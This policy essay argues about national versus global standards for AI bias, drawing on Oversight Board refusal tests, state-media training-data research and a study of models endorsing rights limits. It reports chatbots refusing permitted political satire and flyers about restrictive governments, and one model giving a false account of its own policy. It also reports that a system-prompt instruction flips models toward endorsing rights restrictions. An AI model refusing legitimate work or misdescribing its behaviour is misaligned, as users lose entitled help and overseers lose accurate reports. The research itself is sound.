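People who want every country to set its own standard of acceptable bias don't need accurate surveys of national values. Their main argument is about authority, and it has three steps:

1. Societies hold different values, so they disagree about which leanings in an AI model are acceptable.
2. Nobody outside a society has the authority to settle that disagreement for it.
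3. Each market should therefore set its own standard.

The first step holds for many questions. For example, the EU and Texas disagree about whether a car insurer may charge men and women different prices, though neither has misread the accident statistics.

Disagreement between societies does not show that no society's standard is better than any other's, which is one way to read the second step. Whole societies once defended slavery, and hardly anyone now thinks their view was as good as the view that slavery is wrong. This reading also undermines the conclusion, because if no standard is better than any other, "let each society choose" is no better than "impose yours on everyone". The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection to moral relativism in *Morality* (1972).

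A more plausible reading is that some standards may be better, but a company in California has no right to impose them on Thailand. Many people consider a neighbouring country's inheritance law unjust without thinking that their own parliament may rewrite it. But then someone inside the country must have the authority that the company lacks, and in practice that is the government. An elected government that tolerates criticism has a fair claim to speak for its citizens, but one that jails its critics has a much weaker claim, especially over how a chatbot may describe it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that models inherit from a society's culture from restrictions that Chinese regulation requires companies to apply. Respect for Chinese culture may be a reason to tolerate the inherited biases, but it is a poor reason to accept restrictions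 that officials chose.

Even a popular government may not represent minorities. If nine in ten voters approved of a hiring model that scored Roma applicants lower, the vote would give those applicants no reason to accept the result.

Majorities are also often small. The American free-speech group FIRE cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 55% of Americans supported government restrictions on false information online, even if that somewhat limited free expression. In FIRE's May 2025 poll, about 47% put free political speech first, even if that meant tolerating some deceptive content. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a change in opinion. But an "American standard" on either question would overrule close to half the country.

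If disagreement is a reason to let each country decide what bias is acceptable, rather than set one global standard, it is also a reason to let each city decide, and eventually each user. Users may be the best people to choose a chatbot's tone or point of view. But for credit scores, a bank and its applicants need one rule that covers everyone, including those who would have chosen a different one.

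### A global standard also imposes someone's values

Defenders of local standards can reply that a single global version of a model is no more neutral, because it carries its developer's choices into every market. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a model's region of origin influences its answers through the training data, the languages its developer supports and the developer's moderation policies.

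The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with 48 votes in favor and eight abstentions, including Saudi Arabia's. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Many governments have since accepted similar obligations. Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey have all joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. China has signed but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. The Thai government therefore has little basis for calling free expression a foreign value. The Saudi government has a stronger case for saying so, though its critics at home never had a say in whether to join.

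Democracies also make demands of chatbots. *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) compares a Dutch warning about chatbots and elections with the American campaign for "neutral" models. A provider that claims to follow the standard of "free countries" would still have to specify which country's standard it means.

A global standard imposes values, but how much this matters depends on what the standard covers. Allowing a chatbot to write satire about kings doesn't force anyone to request it, whereas forbidding it restricts people who want it. The case for a global standard is therefore fairly strong for rules about what a chatbot refuses. It is weaker for default answers on questions such as euthanasia, where the provider's choice shapes what people are told when they never asked for a point of view.

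### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The argument for local standards also assumes that each country's standard affects only that country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Meta created and funds the Board to review its decisions about social media posts, but the study also covered Meta's competitors.

In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

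The targets were four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

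On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
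| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models, so the company's exposure to foreign law cannot by itself explain why only one of them refused. The Board also estimated that, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is very uncertain.

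Taiwan did not fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Something other than Taiwan's own law, perhaps its dispute with China, must have raised the rate.

For the other requests, refusal rates hardly depended on the type of government. The models refused 41% of opinion requests about both permissive and restrictive governments, and more than 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 133 of the 232 answers that advised against protest in a restrictive country, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries.

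This points to a less sinister explanation than censorship. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. A model normally sees the text of a request but not the sender's internet address, so it could reasonably treat the sender as a demonstrator in Riyadh who risked prison. The models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. The Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to speak out against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but that person would probably say the protest was in Brisbane, and the test did not include such a request.

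The models' stated reasons are harder to excuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising the Saudi crown prince. In one refusal, it wrote that it could not produce such material about any specific political leader, but it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Board could not determine whether the pattern came from the training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. *An Export We Don't Want*, a commentary by Board member Suzor, suggests that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects. The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond and got no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

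### State media in the training data

In May 2026 *Nature* published a study by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues that tested languages other than English. The researchers argue that when a government controls its country's press, it also shapes the text that models use to learn the country's language. They summarise the work in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, and UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* gives more of the figures.

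The researchers first compared a large open training dataset with Chinese state-coordinated media. More than 3.1 million documents in the dataset shared substantial phrasing with that media. These made up about 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language text, about 40 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 23%. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a provider that excluded those sites would still keep most of the matches.

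The team then continued training a small open model on state-scripted news. Its answers were more favourable to the government than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time. Answering in Chinese, one model called China an autocracy before the extra training and a democracy afterwards. The researchers interpret this cautiously, because text a model has seen recently influences it more.

They then asked commercial chatbots the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On questions unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance, so the models were not more positive about everything in Chinese. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy, it said that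 China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that the answer depends on how you define democracy.

A comparison of 37 countries found a similar pattern, with governments that control the media more tightly getting more favourable answers in their own language than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the work on newer models and reported the results on the site solomonmg. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation is strong, but countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and researchers have traced the influence through the training data only for China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

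The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. That makes the finding a bigger problem for local standards, because a provider that adds local text to reflect a people's values may end up reflecting their government's official statements instead. The effect also extends to people who speak the language in other countries, so a Chinese speaker in Singapore may get the same answers as one in Shanghai.

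State media probably does not explain most of the refusals that the Oversight Board found. In the Board's English-language test, the models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments, which would be surprising if they had absorbed state media's praise of those governments. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception on China, where all 60 of its opinions favoured the authorities.

### Keeping a local restriction local

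Calvet-Bademunt (2026) warns in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so foreign governments may shape the answers American voters get from AI. His team studied 12 countries and regions and found that governments often rely on existing laws, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda, rather than new AI laws. Laws written for pamphlets and broadcasters don't specify what a chatbot may say, so a cautious provider may refuse more than the law requires.

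Social media companies have sometimes dealt with such laws by geo-blocking, which hides a post in one country and leaves it visible elsewhere. A chatbot provider could do the same with a filter that blocks satire about the Thai king only for users in Thailand. If the provider instead trained its worldwide model to refuse requests for such satire, it would refuse users in every country.

When a provider decides to obey a restrictive law, a separate filter for that country harms fewer people than a change to the shared model. Critics of local standards tend to overlook this advantage of country-specific versions. But a filter only helps with deliberate restrictions, because a provider cannot geo-block a slant it doesn't know its model has.

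### Who answers for a refusal

Suppose a newspaper in Brisbane buys a writing tool from a small company, which built it on a large provider's model. The tool refuses to write a caption for a cartoon of the Saudi crown prince. The small company says it never set the tool to avoid the subject. The provider says its customers are responsible for their own products. Both statements could be true, which would leave the newspaper with nobody to complain to.

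The Oversight Board would place much of the responsibility on the provider, since a deployer may find it hard to override a restriction built into the model. The Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say that companies should address harms directly linked to them through their business relationships. Companies should also look for ways to honour human rights even when local law conflicts with those rights. The principles are a sensible basis for dividing responsibility, but they are not a treaty, and a newspaper could not sue a provider for ignoring them.

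Responsibility is even harder to assign when the deployer is a government. A ministry that orders a slanted chatbot may also write the speech laws and oversee the regulator that hears complaints. The provider can say it followed local law, and the ministry can say an American company built the model.

Outsiders also struggle to find out what governments have asked of AI companies. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes the Oversight Board's freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' responses, or had asked companies to make models produce, avoid or promote particular content or opinions.

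None of the agencies supplied the information. Most said they did not have it or had no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding some of it, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence. The South African department never formally replied. These answers show that a citizen who suspects governments of secretly pressuring AI companies has little chance of confirming it. They don't prove that such pressure exists, because an agency that has made no requests has no records to release.

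The companies disclose slightly more. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with, but these counts don't show whether a government asked for a different answer about an election. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may tell the users affected.

### More versions than anyone can test

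A test result applies only to the version tested. The Oversight Board's design takes 1,400 answers per model. If a provider offered 30 national versions and updated each once a month, testing every update would take 504,000 answers a year in English alone. Software can collect and sort most of these, but people have to check the sorting. The Board had two people review each of 390 answers sampled from all ten models. At the same rate, each monthly round of 30 versions would need 2,340 judgements, many of them by native speakers of different languages. A provider with billions in revenue could easily pay for this, but a small independent group would struggle to keep up.

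Testers may not know which version of a chatbot they are testing. Wang and Suresh, who studied which country's institutions chatbots assume, note that providers may add instructions, filters or localisation that an outside tester cannot see. Their results therefore describe the service as it was when they tested it, and the provider could change it without announcing a new model.

Users know even less. Someone who travels from Tallinn to Abu Dhabi may not know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the country on their account, the country of their internet connection or the language of their question. Asking the chatbot doesn't help, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a fluent but incorrect account of its policy on political leaders.

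Some users will leave for open models, which they can run themselves and retrain to remove restrictions. This option protects people with the skill and equipment to use it, and it limits how far a government can control what its citizens read. But retraining can also remove a ban on discrimination or on messages that manipulate voters, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Open models can also have restrictions of their own, so switching to one may not reduce refusals. Both DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick have public weights, and each refused at least 30% of the Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments, a higher rate than Gemini 3 Flash, which is a closed model.

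### What a floor could require

Four remedies address different parts of these problems.

| Remedy | What it would fix | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A human-rights floor | Local versions that discriminate, persecute or deceive | The provider, through training and contracts; lawmakers where the provider is based; large buyers |
| Published differences between versions | Users and customers who don't know what the provider changed | Consumer-protection agencies, if a provider breaks a promise to publish; lawmakers, if they require publication |
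| Independent tests of each version | Slants that the provider missed or concealed | Regulators and buyers that make access for testers a condition of sale |
| A shared audit procedure with local thresholds | Results that nobody can compare between countries | Standards bodies for the procedure; national regulators for the thresholds |

A demanding floor would require every version to help with peaceful criticism of any government. A provider that adopted it could not lawfully offer a chatbot in some countries, and people there would lose its help with homework and tax forms. A more modest floor would let a version refuse but require it to say the law was the reason. It would also ban false statements on a government's behalf and help identifying critics. More countries would tolerate that, but a Thai user still would not get the limerick. OpenAI's red lines and removal notices resemble the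 modest floor, although it promises the notices only in its own consumer products.

Whichever minimum standard a provider chooses, it cannot simply tell the model to respect human rights and trust the model's judgement. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, then translated them so that there were 1,152 across eight languages. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with mild and severe restrictions imposed during normal times, civil unrest or natural disasters. Another model rated eleven models' answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

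Most models endorsed restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, had an average endorsement score of 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also endorsed limits on economic and social rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They endorsed limits more readily when these were imposed during natural disasters.

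A high score is not always a fault. Few people would object to closing roads during a flood, even though it limits freedom of movement. But a floor is supposed to be the same for everyone, so a score that changes with the language is a problem whichever answer is right. Some of the variation may come from machine translation, especially in Zulu. The two people who checked the ratings gave the same score only 56% of the time, though they were within one point 95% of the time.

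Instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers used the system prompt to tell each model to staunchly defend either individual rights or government authority. In English, the two instructions produced average scores 3.10 points apart, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without instructions and almost 5 when told to defend government authority. Deployers write system prompts, so a ministry could have undone a floor in most of these models with one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 when told to defend government authority, which suggests that training can make a floor hold. However, the instruction had the least effect on it in English, and in many of the countries that need a floor, the people who most need protection use other languages.

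Enforcement would depend mainly on the countries where the providers are based. The United States has the most leverage over American companies, but its demands conflict with one another and concern ideological bias and accuracy at home. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the premise of the Federal Trade Commission's proposal speculative and contrasts it with the real problem the Oversight Board found. Large customers might act sooner. For example, an international organisation could require any model it buys to pass a test under hostile instructions in every language its staff use.

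### Publishing and testing the differences

A useful list of differences would name each subject that a version treats differently, the law or request behind the change, and whether the provider made it with a filter, instructions or post-training. The Oversight Board asks for most of this. It wants providers to tell users which country's restriction affected an answer, publish their policies on government demands that conflict with human rights, and tell the companies that build on their models about risks.

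Publishing the list would help the newspaper in Brisbane find out whom to blame, and would let citizens argue about a restriction they could not otherwise see. But the restriction would remain, and a government could forbid the provider to disclose it. The list would also omit anything the provider had not noticed, such as the influence of state media on answers in Chinese.

Independent tests can find those omissions. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) describes one, in which a think tank tested eight chatbots and ranked the AI laws of six jurisdictions. The main obstacle is access. Outside testers can't use a version that runs only on a government's own computers, and a tester in Bangkok who requests insulting verses about the king might be committing a crime. The provider could solve both problems by giving every version a public identifier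 and letting approved testers use it from abroad, but has little reason to do so unless a regulator or a customer insists.

A shared procedure would make the tests comparable. Jafta and colleagues proposed one for systems that score people. Its steps are the same everywhere, and each regulator openly declares its own threshold. The idea could extend to chatbots. Suppose auditors ask the Thai version of a chatbot for 100 limericks about the king, 100 about the prime minister and 100 about foreign leaders, and it refuses 100, 60 and 5 of them, respectively. Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy covers the king, queen, heir and regent, so it explains the refusals about the king but not those about the prime minister. The Thai regulator could still set a threshold that allows 60 refusals, but it would have to do so publicly, with the audit showing that the chatbot protected the prime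 minister more than that law required.
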